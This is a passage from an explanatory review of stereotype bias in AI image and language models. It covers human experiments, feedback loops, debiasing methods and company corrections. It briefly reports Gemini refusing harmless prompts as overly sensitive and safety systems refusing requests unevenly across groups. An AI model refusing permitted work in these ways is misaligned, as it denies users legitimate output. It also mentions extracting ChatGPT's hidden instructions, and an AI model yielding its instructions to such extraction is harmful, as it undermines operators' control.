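The same paper tested the language model GPT-4o mini, which wrote nearly 40,000 résumés. Applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less experience than applicants with men's names. When the model scored the résumés, it rated older men highest. No participants read the résumés, so this part shows a stereotype in the model but does not measure its effect on people.

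The evidence on hiring is also indirect. Participants in the control group preferred older employees for occupations they saw as male, but they hadn't looked at any pictures of occupations, so that correlation can't show that pictures changed whom people would hire.

### Does the change last?

The best evidence on how long the effect lasts comes from a follow-up three days after the 2024 experiment. Participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair men with science and women with liberal arts. Only those who had searched for images still showed a stronger bias than the control group.

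Guilbeault and colleagues call their results from this test suggestive. The scores varied more between their studies than people's direct ratings did, and the difference between the image and text groups wasn't statistically significant right after the experiment. The follow-up doesn't show whether the direct ratings stayed more extreme.

Glickman and Sharot didn't test how long the effects lasted, and they name this as an open question. In the task with sad and happy faces, people's bias grew as they interacted more with the network. Before using it, they had lost a small initial bias through practice, without anyone correcting them. They might lose a bias learned from the network in the same way.

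### Decisions about job applicants

Many companies that screen applicants with AI leave the final decision to a person. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025) tested whether that person corrects a biased recommendation. Their 528 participants read résumés for 16 jobs, including nurse practitioner and housekeeper. In each of four rounds, they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good résumés, and the fifth was unqualified. Anyone who rejected the unqualified candidate had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

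The researchers simulated the AI's advice. When the advice was moderately biased towards white candidates, it favoured them at the same rates as three real language models had. The researchers also tested the same bias in reverse. Severely biased advice recommended candidates from only one group. The table shows the share of cases in which the advice, or the participants, favoured white candidates.

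| Advice | Advice, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | Advice, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Severely favours white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderately favours the others | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severely favours the others | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

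People closely followed moderately biased advice, whichever way it was biased, and resisted severely biased advice only a little, so human review would have removed almost none of the bias.

However, the four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants could use the advice to break a tie without choosing a weaker candidate. They might follow it less when one applicant is clearly better. The round without advice always came first, so the experiment can't show whether people kept favouring a group after the advice stopped. They may have repeated the AI's bias in their choices without coming to share it.

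Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested whether AI-generated pictures affect how viewers judge people who aren't in them. Their 570 participants rated applicants for a customer service job. Each group saw some profiles with either ordinary photographs, retouched photographs or AI-generated faces. Mixed in with these were 12 real candidates, the same for every group.

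Participants who saw the AI faces advanced 72.5% of the real candidates to an interview, compared with 77.4% among those who saw ordinary photographs. They also rated the real candidates as slightly less hireable and less trustworthy. Retouched photographs had no such effect, but the retouching was mild, so this may have been a weak test.

The researchers had deliberately picked very attractive AI faces, rated 5.75 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.99 for the real faces. Real candidates may simply have looked worse beside them. That would be a contrast effect, which is different from learning to expect a certain kind of person in a job. Alvero and colleagues can't isolate the cause, because the AI faces also differed from the real ones in polish and demographic mix.

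### Counter-stereotyped advice and warnings

If people follow a model's outputs, changing the outputs should change their judgements. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four experiments with 782 participants. In the first two, people looked at a stranger's face and picked two of six character traits to describe the person. They did this without help for 24 faces, and for another 24 with two traits highlighted, supposedly by an AI. Earlier raters had scored how strongly each trait is associated with women or men.

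People already chose more stereotyped traits when they worked alone. Stereotyped advice increased this bias, and counter-stereotyped advice reversed it. The pattern was similar when GPT-3.5 wrote the advice as short character descriptions.

Allan and colleagues conclude that counter-stereotyped advice is less influential than stereotyped advice. In their second experiment, participants' final bias was 46% as large as the bias in stereotyped advice, but 29% as large as the bias in counter-stereotyped advice. These figures include the bias that people started with, so they could differ even if both kinds of advice had equal influence. For example, if people started with a stereotyped bias 8.5% as large as the bias in the advice, and either kind of advice moved them by 37.5 percentage points, they would end at 46% in the stereotyped direction or 29% in the counter-stereotyped direction.

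Participants followed counter-stereotyped advice less often than stereotyped advice for men's faces, but followed both equally often for women's faces. Allan and colleagues measured all these effects while the advice was on the screen, so the reversal may not last once the advice is gone.

Accurate outputs can also improve people's independent judgements. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points, while an accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were about equally strong.

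The evidence that warnings help is weaker. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test on race and status before they read the résumés. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that this reduced bias by 13%. In the paper, the reduction is only a trend. The effect of taking the test first differed significantly between high-status and low-status jobs, but no comparison between individual conditions was significant.

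For high-status jobs, even participants who called the AI's recommendations poor were influenced by them. They were about 45% less likely to favour white candidates when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. Glickman and Sharot suggest that making people aware of an AI's influence might reduce it, but they haven't tested this.

### From people back to a model

There is little evidence on how much AI has already changed the photographs, captions and ratings that people supply to later models. According to Communications of the ACM, phrases from chatbots, such as "let me check and get back to you", are becoming more common in everyday conversation. But people used such phrases before chatbots existed, and a change in wording needn't carry a stereotype.

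A rough calculation shows why it matters whether people's judgements return to normal. Suppose that 75% of people's own pictures of engineers show men, and that people see images from the previous section's invented model, which squares the odds of drawing a man. Let *c* be the fraction of the way that people move towards what they see. If seeing real engineers keeps returning people's expectations to the original mix, the formula for synthetic data applies, with *c* in place of the synthetic share. If *c* is one ninth, as in the experiment on financial managers, the share of men in people's own pictures settles at about 77%.

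If people keep their changed expectations, each round starts from those instead of the original 75%. The share of men then reaches about 89% after ten rounds and keeps rising towards 100%. Both versions assume that people's pictures fully reflect their changed expectations and that each model learns only from those pictures. Years of exposure could also produce a larger *c* than one short session did.

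Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji argued in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (July 2026) that biases are already compounding with each generation of models, because biased outputs shape people's decisions and the results enter the text and feedback that train the next model.

Their commentary contains no new data. The only study it cites on how model outputs influence people is the hiring study by Wilson and colleagues, which didn't test whether the bias lasted. It cites several studies in which newer models were more biased than older ones, but it doesn't measure whether people's changed decisions entered the training data. The increase in bias between versions could have other causes.

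Bias also doesn't always grow from one version to the next. In the comparison of four Stable Diffusion generations described earlier, the newest underrepresented women the least relative to their share of the workforce. For beauty bias, Alvero and colleagues found that the gap between people's attractiveness ratings of generated faces and of photographs shrank slightly between two OpenAI models but grew across three versions of Midjourney.

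Marin-Llobet and colleagues want developers to keep older models and give outside researchers access to versions from each stage of training, which would make it easier to trace a bias over time. To attribute an increase in bias to people who had seen AI outputs, researchers would also need to compare them with people who hadn't. *Many Mickles Make a Muckle* presents evidence that gender stereotypes can re-emerge as people pass information to one another, even without AI.

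## Can changing the training data or the model remove the stereotypes?

Reducing the skew in a model's outputs would also weaken the feedback loops. Attempts to reduce it are called debiasing, and researchers have made them at every stage, from the training data to the finished picture or text. Most methods aim for a target distribution, the mix of groups that the outputs should show, and most studies choose an equal split. Their results measure how much a method weakened a stereotype, but they don't separate amplification from reproduction. For example, a method that brings the invented engineers to 50% women has corrected more than the amplification, because women were only 25% of the engineers in the training pictures.

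### Changing the training data

Rebalancing the data is the most direct remedy, but it can require discarding many pictures or repeating some of them. Women were 17.6% of the mechanics in the training sample that Seshadri and colleagues studied. To balance 1,000 such pictures, a developer could keep the 176 women and an equal number of men, and discard the other 648 pictures. Repeating each picture of a woman nearly five times would avoid this loss but make the model more likely to memorise those pictures.

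A faithful model trained on the balanced set would still generate mostly men for a neutral prompt, because of the caption effect described earlier. If captions state a gender for 68% of the women and 30% of the men, a set of 50 women and 50 men has 16 women and 35 men with neutral captions. Only 31% of the people generated for a neutral prompt would then be women. To reach 50%, women would have to make up about 69% of the training pictures.

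Changing the captions would deal with this more directly. If captions mentioned gender equally often for women and men, neutral prompts would produce women and men in the same proportions as the training pictures. Removing gender from every caption would have the same effect, but the model could not learn what "a female mechanic" means.

Guidance also changes the share of women needed in the training data. Suppose that a developer wants 40% women in the outputs and that guidance squares the odds, as in the earlier examples. Training on 40% women would give only 31%, so the training share would have to be 45%. For a target of 20%, it would have to be 33%. Each correction works for only one guidance scale and one prompt wording.

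Biderman and colleagues list this as an open problem in their position paper on training dynamics. They imagine a developer who wants an image model to show women in each profession as often as US labour statistics do. They write that matching the share of women in the training data to those statistics isn't enough, and that no existing training method achieves the target. They want theories that predict a model's outputs from its data, so that developers could choose the right data beforehand or rebalance it during training when a bias starts to appear.

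Balancing the training data on one attribute can also worsen bias on another. In their biography experiment, Proskurina and colleagues balanced the professions but not gender. The gender gap rose from 10.32 points to 13.18 after training on the human-written biographies, although a change of that size could be due to chance.

Another way to change the data is to add counterfactual examples. For every sentence such as "the engineer finished his report", a program adds a copy with "her", and vice versa. If 75 of 100 sentences say "his" and 25 say "her", the enlarged set has 100 of each. The method equalises only the words on the program's swap list, and it produces false sentences about real people. For pictures, someone has to generate or edit the counterfactual version, and a model used for this can add its own stereotypes.

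### Fine-tuning towards a target distribution

Developers can measure a model's outputs and adjust the model until the outputs match a target, which avoids having to predict the effect of the data. Shen, Du and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023). The model is now old, but later studies still use the method as a baseline.

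For gender, each training step starts with 24 pictures generated from one prompt. A program finds the largest face in each picture, and a classifier estimates the probability that it shows a woman. The method then assigns the pictures target genders that require as little change as possible.

To do this, the method uses random sets of 24 labels drawn from the target distribution. An even target gives 12 women on average, but any one set may contain 10 or 14. Within each set, the "woman" labels go to the pictures that the classifier rates most likely to show women. The method averages over the possible sets and keeps a picture's target only if that target is at least 80% certain.

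With 24 pictures and an even target, the ten that look most female get the target "woman", the ten that look most male get "man", and the middle four get none. If the model drew four women and 20 men, six of the pictures of men now have the target "woman". The alignment loss measures how far the pictures are from their targets:

*L*_align = (1/*N*) Σ −log *h*(target | picture)

Here *N* is the number of pictures, *h* is the classifier's probability for the target gender, and the sum covers the pictures that have a target. Suppose the classifier is 90% sure of the gender in every picture. The 14 pictures that already match their targets each contribute −log 0.9 = 0.105, and the six that don't each contribute −log 0.1 = 2.303. The loss is (14 × 0.105 + 6 × 2.303)/24 = 0.64, and almost all of it comes from those six pictures.

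Minimising this loss alone could ruin the pictures, so the full loss has two more parts:

*L* = *L*_align + *λ*_img *L*_img + *λ*_face *L*_face

*L*_img measures how much each picture differs from the one the original model makes from the same starting noise. Its weight, *λ*_img, is 8 if the original picture already has the target gender. If the gender has to change, the weight is 1.6 outside the face and 0.32 on the face, so that the face can change more. *L*_face keeps faces realistic by comparing each one with the most similar face in a collection of real photographs.

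Reducing the loss requires tracing its effect back through about 20 denoising steps. When Shen and colleagues calculated this exactly, the contributions from different steps multiplied together and became so large and erratic that a test loss didn't fall in 1,000 training steps. They solved the problem by treating the noisy picture at each denoising step as fixed, which removes the multiplied terms.

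The researchers trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. They measured gender bias as the difference between the shares of women and men, averaged over prompts. It fell from 0.67, equivalent to a split of about 84 to 16, to 0.23, or about 62 to 38. With only 60 pictures per prompt, even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.10 by chance.

The score for race is the average difference in share between every pair of four broad groups. The original score of 0.42 would result if one group made up 88% of the people and the others 4% each. The table gives the results of three separate training runs.

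| Model | Gender bias | Racial bias |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Trained to balance gender | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Trained to balance race | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Trained to balance both | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Training the model to reduce bias in one attribute did not reduce bias in the other and may have slightly increased it. Training on both attributes reduced bias in both, but the share of pictures showing people aged about 40 or over fell from 20.2% to 14.7%. Shen and colleagues added a target of 25% older people, and their average share rose to 24.8%, although individual occupations still varied. Developers therefore have to specify every attribute they want the training to correct.

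The improvement partly carried over to other prompts. On 40 prompts based on real captions, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting", gender bias was 0.32 after joint training. Racial bias fell from 0.39 in the original model to 0.30, so most of it remained. Sports needed their own training prompts, and even then gender bias fell only from 0.56 to 0.37.

Each training run took about 48 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. Changing the denoising network also damaged skin texture, and the model learned to produce some faces that got the intended gender label from the classifier but looked like another gender to people. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend changing only the text encoder or the prompt. Adjusting five artificial words in front of the prompt reduced gender bias to 0.24. The method can only balance the groups that its classifiers recognise, so it doesn't help non-binary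 people or people of mixed race.

### Editing the link between words and pictures

Some methods change a few of the model's parameters directly, without training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit the cross-attention layers, which connect the words of a prompt to regions of the picture. In these layers, a matrix *W* converts a word's embedding, *c*, into information that the image network can use. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) looks for a new matrix that minimises

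Σ ‖*Wc* − *v*\*‖² + Σ ‖*Wc* − *W*_old *c*‖²

The first sum covers the concepts to change, such as "doctor", and *v*\* is the desired output for each. The second covers concepts that should stay as they are. A formula gives the best *W* exactly, so one update takes less than a minute. But a single matrix can't fully separate words with very similar embeddings, so an edit to "doctor" may also affect "teacher".

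To balance gender, UCE adds some of the direction for "female" or "male" to the desired output for "doctor". It generates test pictures, uses CLIP to count the women and men, adjusts the amount and repeats. Once a profession comes within five percentage points of the target, UCE adds it to the list of concepts to preserve.

Unified Concept Editing reduced the average gap between women and men across 35 professions from 0.67 to 0.22. TIME, an earlier editing method without a list of concepts to preserve, reduced the average only to 0.44. For librarians, Unified Concept Editing reduced the gap from 0.86 to 0.07. Gandikota and colleagues judged changes in race by eye because they didn't trust automatic labels.

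They also found that some stereotypes depend on combinations of words. The prompt "a person" produced images of men 50% of the time, but "successful person" did so 88% of the time. The figure was 48% for "a black person" and 96% for "a native american person", so adding Native American people to a set of pictures could also raise the share of men. *MIST* (2024) tried to balance several attributes at once by editing only the marker that closes the prompt, which seems to carry the meaning of the whole prompt.

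Researchers still use UCE on newer systems. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) includes it as a baseline because it works on any model with suitable cross-attention layers. However, the paper notes that such edits vary in how well they preserve unrelated features.

### Changing the text embeddings

The embedding of a neutral prompt can already lean towards one gender. *LightFair* (2025) found that CLIP's embedding for "CEO" was closer to the average picture of a man than to that of a woman, while the reverse was true for "nurse". Across 80 occupations, the larger the difference between the two distances, the more skewed the generated pictures were. In a smaller test on six occupations, the denoising network then increased the imbalance.

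LightFair fine-tunes the text encoder so that the embedding of a neutral prompt is equally far from that of each group. The main term in its loss is the standard deviation of these distances. If "CEO" is 0.70 from men and 0.76 from women, this term is 0.03, and it falls to zero when the distances match. Other terms keep the embedding close to its original meaning and the picture quality similar across groups. The original encoder guides the first quarter of denoising, when the overall layout forms, and the fine-tuned one guides the rest.

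LightFair reduced the measured gender bias of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.73 to 0.30 and its racial bias from 0.54 to 0.18. In the same test, Shen's method was about as effective on racial bias, reducing it to 0.20, but LightFair needed about a quarter of the training effort.

The method worked less well on prompts that didn't follow the training template. On 30 prompts based on real captions, gender bias fell only from 0.61 to 0.48. For pictures of two people, the bias fell from 0.35 to 0.13 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 0.65 to 0.54 on version 2.1. Equal distances don't guarantee equal numbers of women and men, probably because the proof that links them relies on simplifying assumptions.

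### Steering each picture

Steering changes how a trained model generates each picture without changing the model itself. *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) checks the prompt against a table of occupations known to produce skewed pictures. If the prompt contains one, the program picks a gender at random with a set probability and adds a guidance term that pushes the picture towards that gender and away from the other. Users can change the probability to aim for any gender ratio.

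In Friedrich's own tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method brought the typical share of women close to the 46 to 54% range that the researchers counted as fair. It does nothing for an occupation that isn't in the table. The result also depends on how often the push succeeds. If the model draws only men by default and half of its attempts to draw a woman fail, a 50% target gives 25% women.

*FairGen* (2025) is a later steering method that is also meant to maintain any chosen distribution. The user decides which distribution is fair.

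Steering and editing can both change other parts of an image as well as the person. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, used the prompt "face of successful man with his house". The original Stable Diffusion drew men from a narrow range of racial backgrounds. The editing method UCE and the steering method Interpret Diffusion added more Black and Indian men, but also changed the houses' materials and style in ways that linked some racial groups with poor or run-down homes. This would count as a success if only the men's race were measured, even though the new pictures contain a stereotype that the old ones didn't.

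Park's alternative, entanglement-free attention, adds a small network to some of the cross-attention layers. For each point in the picture, the network predicts how strongly to add an attribute such as "female". Park and colleagues trained it on the model's own pictures, made from prompts such as "a female person", using an automatic outline of the person in each one.

During training, when the prompt already specifies a woman, a penalty trains the network to add nothing. When the prompt specifies a man but the training picture shows a woman, the network must reconstruct the woman inside the outline, and a penalty discourages changes outside it. After training, the network no longer needs outlines. The program picks an attribute at random for each picture, and the network adds it mainly to the face and body.

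Park and colleagues report that their method balanced the groups while preserving the rest of the scene better than earlier methods. But it learned "female" from the model's own pictures of women, so any stereotyped clothing or expression inside the outline could carry over.

### Debiasing language models

Developers can try to reduce stereotypes in text by fine-tuning a model on counterfactual sentences, changing its internal representations or intervening as it writes. Proskurina and colleagues cite examples of each. Liang and colleagues (2020) trained with counterfactual sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed the information about a protected attribute that a linear classifier could recover from a model's representations, though a more complex classifier might still have recovered the attribute. Schick and colleagues (2021) had a model reduce its own bias as it chose words.

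*FairSteer* (2025) works on a model's activations, the numbers that its layers calculate while processing text. It needs no retraining and has three steps:

- A small linear classifier learns to detect activations that signal bias.
- Pairs of biased and unbiased prompts supply a steering vector, a direction that leads from one kind of activation to the other.
- While the model is running, the program adds the vector when the classifier detects bias.

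FairSteer reduced bias in question answering, in tests that swap the group named in a prompt, and in open-ended text. This is a wider range of tasks than many methods cover. But the vector depends on the prompt pairs, which may not represent every kind of bias. The paper presents the method as a proof of concept, and users of most commercial models can't apply it because they can't access the activations.

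Balancing the numbers of men and women can leave other associations in place. The invented language model from an earlier section described 60% of its male engineers as ambitious but only 30% of its female ones. If a developer balanced only the pronouns, a count of "he" and "she" would show no bias, but the 30-percentage-point gap in ambition would remain.

The results described earlier suggest a similar pattern in real models. Instruction training added women to OLMo 3's stories but changed the ranking of occupations less, and several commercial models still made stereotyped word associations when they answered without reasoning. This evidence is indirect because neither study tested a dedicated debiasing method. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Ghate and colleagues (2025) suggesting that bias from the first stage of training persists through fine-tuning.

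Instructions require no access to the model itself, but they can change what a model writes about bias more than how it behaves. In *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) asked Mistral's chatbot to assign roles to people and found that its choices could follow stereotypes even when it added a disclaimer. For images, Shen and colleagues tested an older method that adds a sentence to the prompt saying that anyone can have the job, regardless of gender. It reduced gender bias only from 0.67 to 0.56.

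### How well the results hold up

The table compares the main methods. Bias scores are for gender. The last column gives the average change in women's share across guidance scales, which Kim and colleagues measured for two of the methods.

| Method | What it needs | Attributes | New prompts | Several attributes at once | Change with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Classifiers and two days of training | Gender, race, age | 0.32 on prompts from real captions | Yes, if the developer names each one | 19.3 points |
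| UCE | List of concepts and test pictures | Gender, race | 0.59 in Shen's test, down from 0.67 | Possible, but edits can affect other attributes | 13.2 points |
| LightFair | Sample pictures and light training | Gender, race, age | 0.48 on prompts from real captions, down from 0.61 | Gender with race | – |
| Fair Diffusion | Table of occupations, no training | Any that a prompt can describe | Only occupations in the table | Harder when attributes interact | – |
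| Entanglement-free attention | Small added network and outlines of people for training | Gender, race, age | Needs no list of occupations | Gender with race | – |
| FairSteer | Prompt pairs and access to activations | Those in the prompt pairs | Three kinds of text task | Depends on the prompt pairs | Doesn't apply |

The scores depend heavily on who ran the test. Three of the studies measured occupational gender bias in versions of Stable Diffusion and included some of the same methods. These were UCE; debiasVL, which removes gender directions from text embeddings; and Concept Algebra, which removes them from the noise estimates.

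| Method | Gandikota's test | Shen's test | LightFair's test (version 2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| UCE | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| debiasVL | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Concept Algebra | 0.43 | 0.47 | – |

UCE removed two thirds of the bias in its developers' test, little in the second and none in the third. DebiasVL nearly halved the bias in one test and made the pictures almost entirely one gender in another. The tests used different occupations, prompts and versions of the model, any of which could explain the differences. Researchers may also tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. In all three studies, the new method left the least gender bias of the methods in this table, so a developer choosing between them should give more weight to results from teams that didn't develop the method.

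Vladimirova and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to progress is that every study uses its own test, so nobody can tell which remedies work. They illustrate the problem using one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and four groups: Christian and Muslim men and women. The model described job applicants, continued stories, listed workplace incidents and wrote personnel memos, with several wordings, occupations and sampling settings for each task.

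They counted how often the texts contained stereotyped keywords and used 5% as the level at which an auditor might raise a concern. All four groups exceeded that level in the stories, but none did in the memos. Whether the model passed an audit would therefore have depended on which type of text the auditor tested.

Some remedies may also replace biased content with refusals. Vladimirova and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Khorramrouz and Levy, which found that language models' safety systems refused requests at different rates depending on the gender, nationality or religion involved. Many audits omit refusals, so a model that refuses more requests about one group can appear less biased. Vladimirova and colleagues want developers to publish a standard "fairness card" with each result, listing the prompts, the sampling settings, the scoring method and the refusal rate for each group.

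## How have companies corrected their products, and what target should they aim for?

A company can rewrite a user's prompt before the image model receives it, changing who appears in the pictures without retraining the model. If the user types "a nurse", the model might receive "a male nurse of South Asian descent in blue scrubs". Rewriting can introduce stereotypes, as with the cab driver's "weathered face" and the Swiss fondue, but companies have also used it to make the people shown more varied.

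### From DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3

In July 2022, OpenAI announced a correction to DALL-E 2 in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. It applied when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without giving a race or gender, and aimed to make the pictures reflect the diversity of the world's population. After the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI didn't give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. It described the technique only as working "at the system level", outside the image model.

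Some of the bias came from OpenAI's safety filters. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that models trained on filtered data sometimes produced more men and fewer women than models trained on the original data. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that women were overrepresented in the sexual images the filters removed. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters and relied more on narrow ones, partly to reduce this bias.

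DALL-E 3 also made prompt rewriting a visible part of the product. ChatGPT turned each request into a more detailed prompt and sent that to the image model. In an early trial, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to describe more diverse people when a prompt left those details open. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben published an account of instructions that Leben had extracted from the system in December 2023. The instructions told ChatGPT to choose among several ancestries with equal probability, but they had disappeared by the next month.

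OpenAI scored several versions of the system on how closely they followed its own standard for rewriting prompts. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0. Having a second language model revise the prompt again raised the score to 75.3 or 77.1, depending on the model. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0 because the higher-scoring ones were slower and more complex. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another, but the decision shows that slowness and complexity can keep a company from launching a better correction.

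Rewriting also caused new errors. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. A description of one person could affect how another looked. In a picture of a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist, describing the guitarist as Asian tended to make the violinist look Asian too, but describing him as African had no such effect.

### Gemini in February 2024

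Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people in early February 2024, and Google paused the feature about three weeks later. Users had shared Gemini's pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and the app seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024).

Prabhakar Raghavan, then Google's senior vice president responsible for Search, gave the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts because it treated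 them as sensitive.

Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to create pictures of any group, and promised extensive testing before the feature returned. It is unclear from the account whether Google had rewritten prompts, changed the model or done both.

A simple rule can reproduce the first failure. "A German soldier in 1943" mentions neither race nor gender, so a program that checks only whether those details are missing treats it like "a firefighter". But the army and the date make both almost certain. A small minority of Germany's soldiers were non-European, including recruited Indian prisoners of war. If a rule picks one of five ancestries with equal probability, four out of five pictures of a typical soldier will be wrong. If it picks separately for each person in a picture of four soldiers, all four will be white in one of every 625 pictures on average.

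Turning the rule off for historical prompts helps only if the system recognises them, and many contexts limit who could plausibly appear without determining the exact mix. AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025) warns customers that Amazon's image model lacks information on, for example, the demographic mix of the French Foreign Legion in the 1960s. A good picture of the Legion would show some variety, but not the world's demographic mix or an equal split between groups. Amazon leaves customers to judge whether the result suits their purpose.

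### What companies have measured

OpenAI's most detailed figures are in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which compares GPT-4o's image generator with DALL-E 3. Every row of the table except the last gives results for prompts that asked for one person, such as "a doctor".

| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% |
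| People with light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that gave both women and men in 20 pictures | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that gave more than one racial group in 20 pictures | 52% | 85% |
| Matches where history or the prompt fixes the group | 92% | 97% |

The last row covers prompts such as "the founding fathers", where OpenAI expects no variation. It is needed because a test that measured only variety would have given Gemini's images of soldiers a high score.

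GPT-4o improved on every measure in the table, but 54% of the single-person prompts still produced only one gender in 20 pictures. OpenAI also reports Shannon entropy, which for two genders is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of women. It is 0 when everyone has the same gender and 1 for an even split. If every prompt had produced GPT-4o's overall mix of 79% men and 21% women, the score would be 0.74. OpenAI reports 0.27, about what a split of 95 to 5 would give. This is presumably an average over prompts, so the typical prompt was much more lopsided than the overall mix suggests. Prompts for groups were more balanced, with 44% women and a score of 0.95.

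Google published similar figures in *Imagen 3* (2024), the technical report on its next image model after the Gemini episode. Across 140 professions with 100 pictures each, the share of people who looked female rose from 30% with Imagen 2 to 36% with Imagen 3. The share with the lightest skin tones fell from 71% to 59%, and only 0.3% had the darkest tones. About 86% of the women looked younger than 35, compared with 60% of the men. Guilbeault and colleagues found the same age pattern in online images.

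On a separate set of general prompts, the share that produced only one gender fell from 50% to 15%. This measure is useful because a model that draws only female nurses and only male mechanics would look perfectly balanced overall on a test with equal numbers of both prompts. Google also checked prompts about historically or culturally defined groups and found that Imagen 3 "matched user expected behavior", but gave no score.

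Imagen 3's 15% may not be a better result than GPT-4o's 54%, because the two companies used different prompts and Google doesn't state how many pictures it made for each general prompt. If a model draws women 10% of the time, a test with five pictures has a 59% chance of showing only men, while a test with 20 has a 12% chance. Neither company compared its results with its training data or with workforce statistics, so the figures can't show whether the models amplify stereotypes.

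The main documents for later models contain less about representation. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that specialised teams evaluated representation, but gives no results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) both advertise "historically accurate scenes" but give no figures on representation. Both refer readers to the underlying models' cards for more information.

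OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) also give detailed results on blocking harmful pictures but none on gender, race or age. The 2.5 card reports that 1.09% of deliberately difficult prompts got an unsafe picture past the main model's safeguards, but it doesn't report how often that model draws a nurse as a man.

Outside audits suggest the problem remains. In Balestrio's test of Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, 96.4% of the people looked white. Even if every person in Gemini's half of the pictures looked white, the figure for GPT Image would be about 93%, well above the 67% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4o. Different prompts and a different classifier could account for part of the gap, but the results don't suggest that the earlier improvement carried over.

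Google has also tried to limit the data feedback loop. It removed AI-generated pictures from the training data for Imagen 3 and Imagen 4. According to the Imagen 3 report, this was to stop the model from learning flaws and biases from them. Google doesn't report how many such pictures it found or missed.

### Which mix of people is right?

A company can't avoid choosing a default, because a picture of a nurse has to show somebody. Text can leave gender out, but the result isn't always neutral. The language models that called most animals "it" made almost none of the remaining animals female. The table applies five possible targets to two prompts.

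| Target | "A nurse" | "A German soldier in 1943" |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | Half women, half men | Half women, with equal numbers from each racial group |
| Real-world shares | About 87% women, if US registered nurses are the baseline | Almost all white men |
| Training data's shares | The mix found with similar captions | Mostly white men, plus any errors in the online pictures |
| Variety without a quota | Women and men of several backgrounds, in no set proportion | White men of different ages, ranks and builds |
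| Asking the user | Whatever the user wants | Whatever the user wants, including a deliberately unhistorical picture |

The main argument for an equal split is that if pictures of occupations strengthen viewers' gender associations, as Guilbeault's experiment found, then copying today's workforce helps to preserve it. An equal split also treats no group as the exception, and anyone can check it without labour statistics. But it is plainly wrong for the soldier, and each group's share depends on how the company draws up its list of groups. With five racial groups, each gets 20% of the pictures. If the company splits one of them into two, the two new groups together get a third.

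Real-world shares avoid that mistake. Someone who learned about nursing only from pictures that matched those shares would have accurate beliefs about who does the job, and no group could complain that the company had invented its numbers. But the company has to choose which population to match. Nurses in one city, in the United States and in the whole world are different groups, and OpenAI's 2022 target was the world's population as a whole rather than the world's firefighters. For many activities and places, nobody has the statistics. Accurate shares also do little for a male nurse who wants to see people like himself, since about seven in eight pictures would show women.

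Matching the training data is a less demanding target because the company wouldn't have to decide what society should look like. It would only have to stop the model from adding its own skew, which would also leave no added skew for a feedback loop to compound. But images on the web can exaggerate the stereotypes in the workforce, and a model that matched them would repeat the exaggeration.

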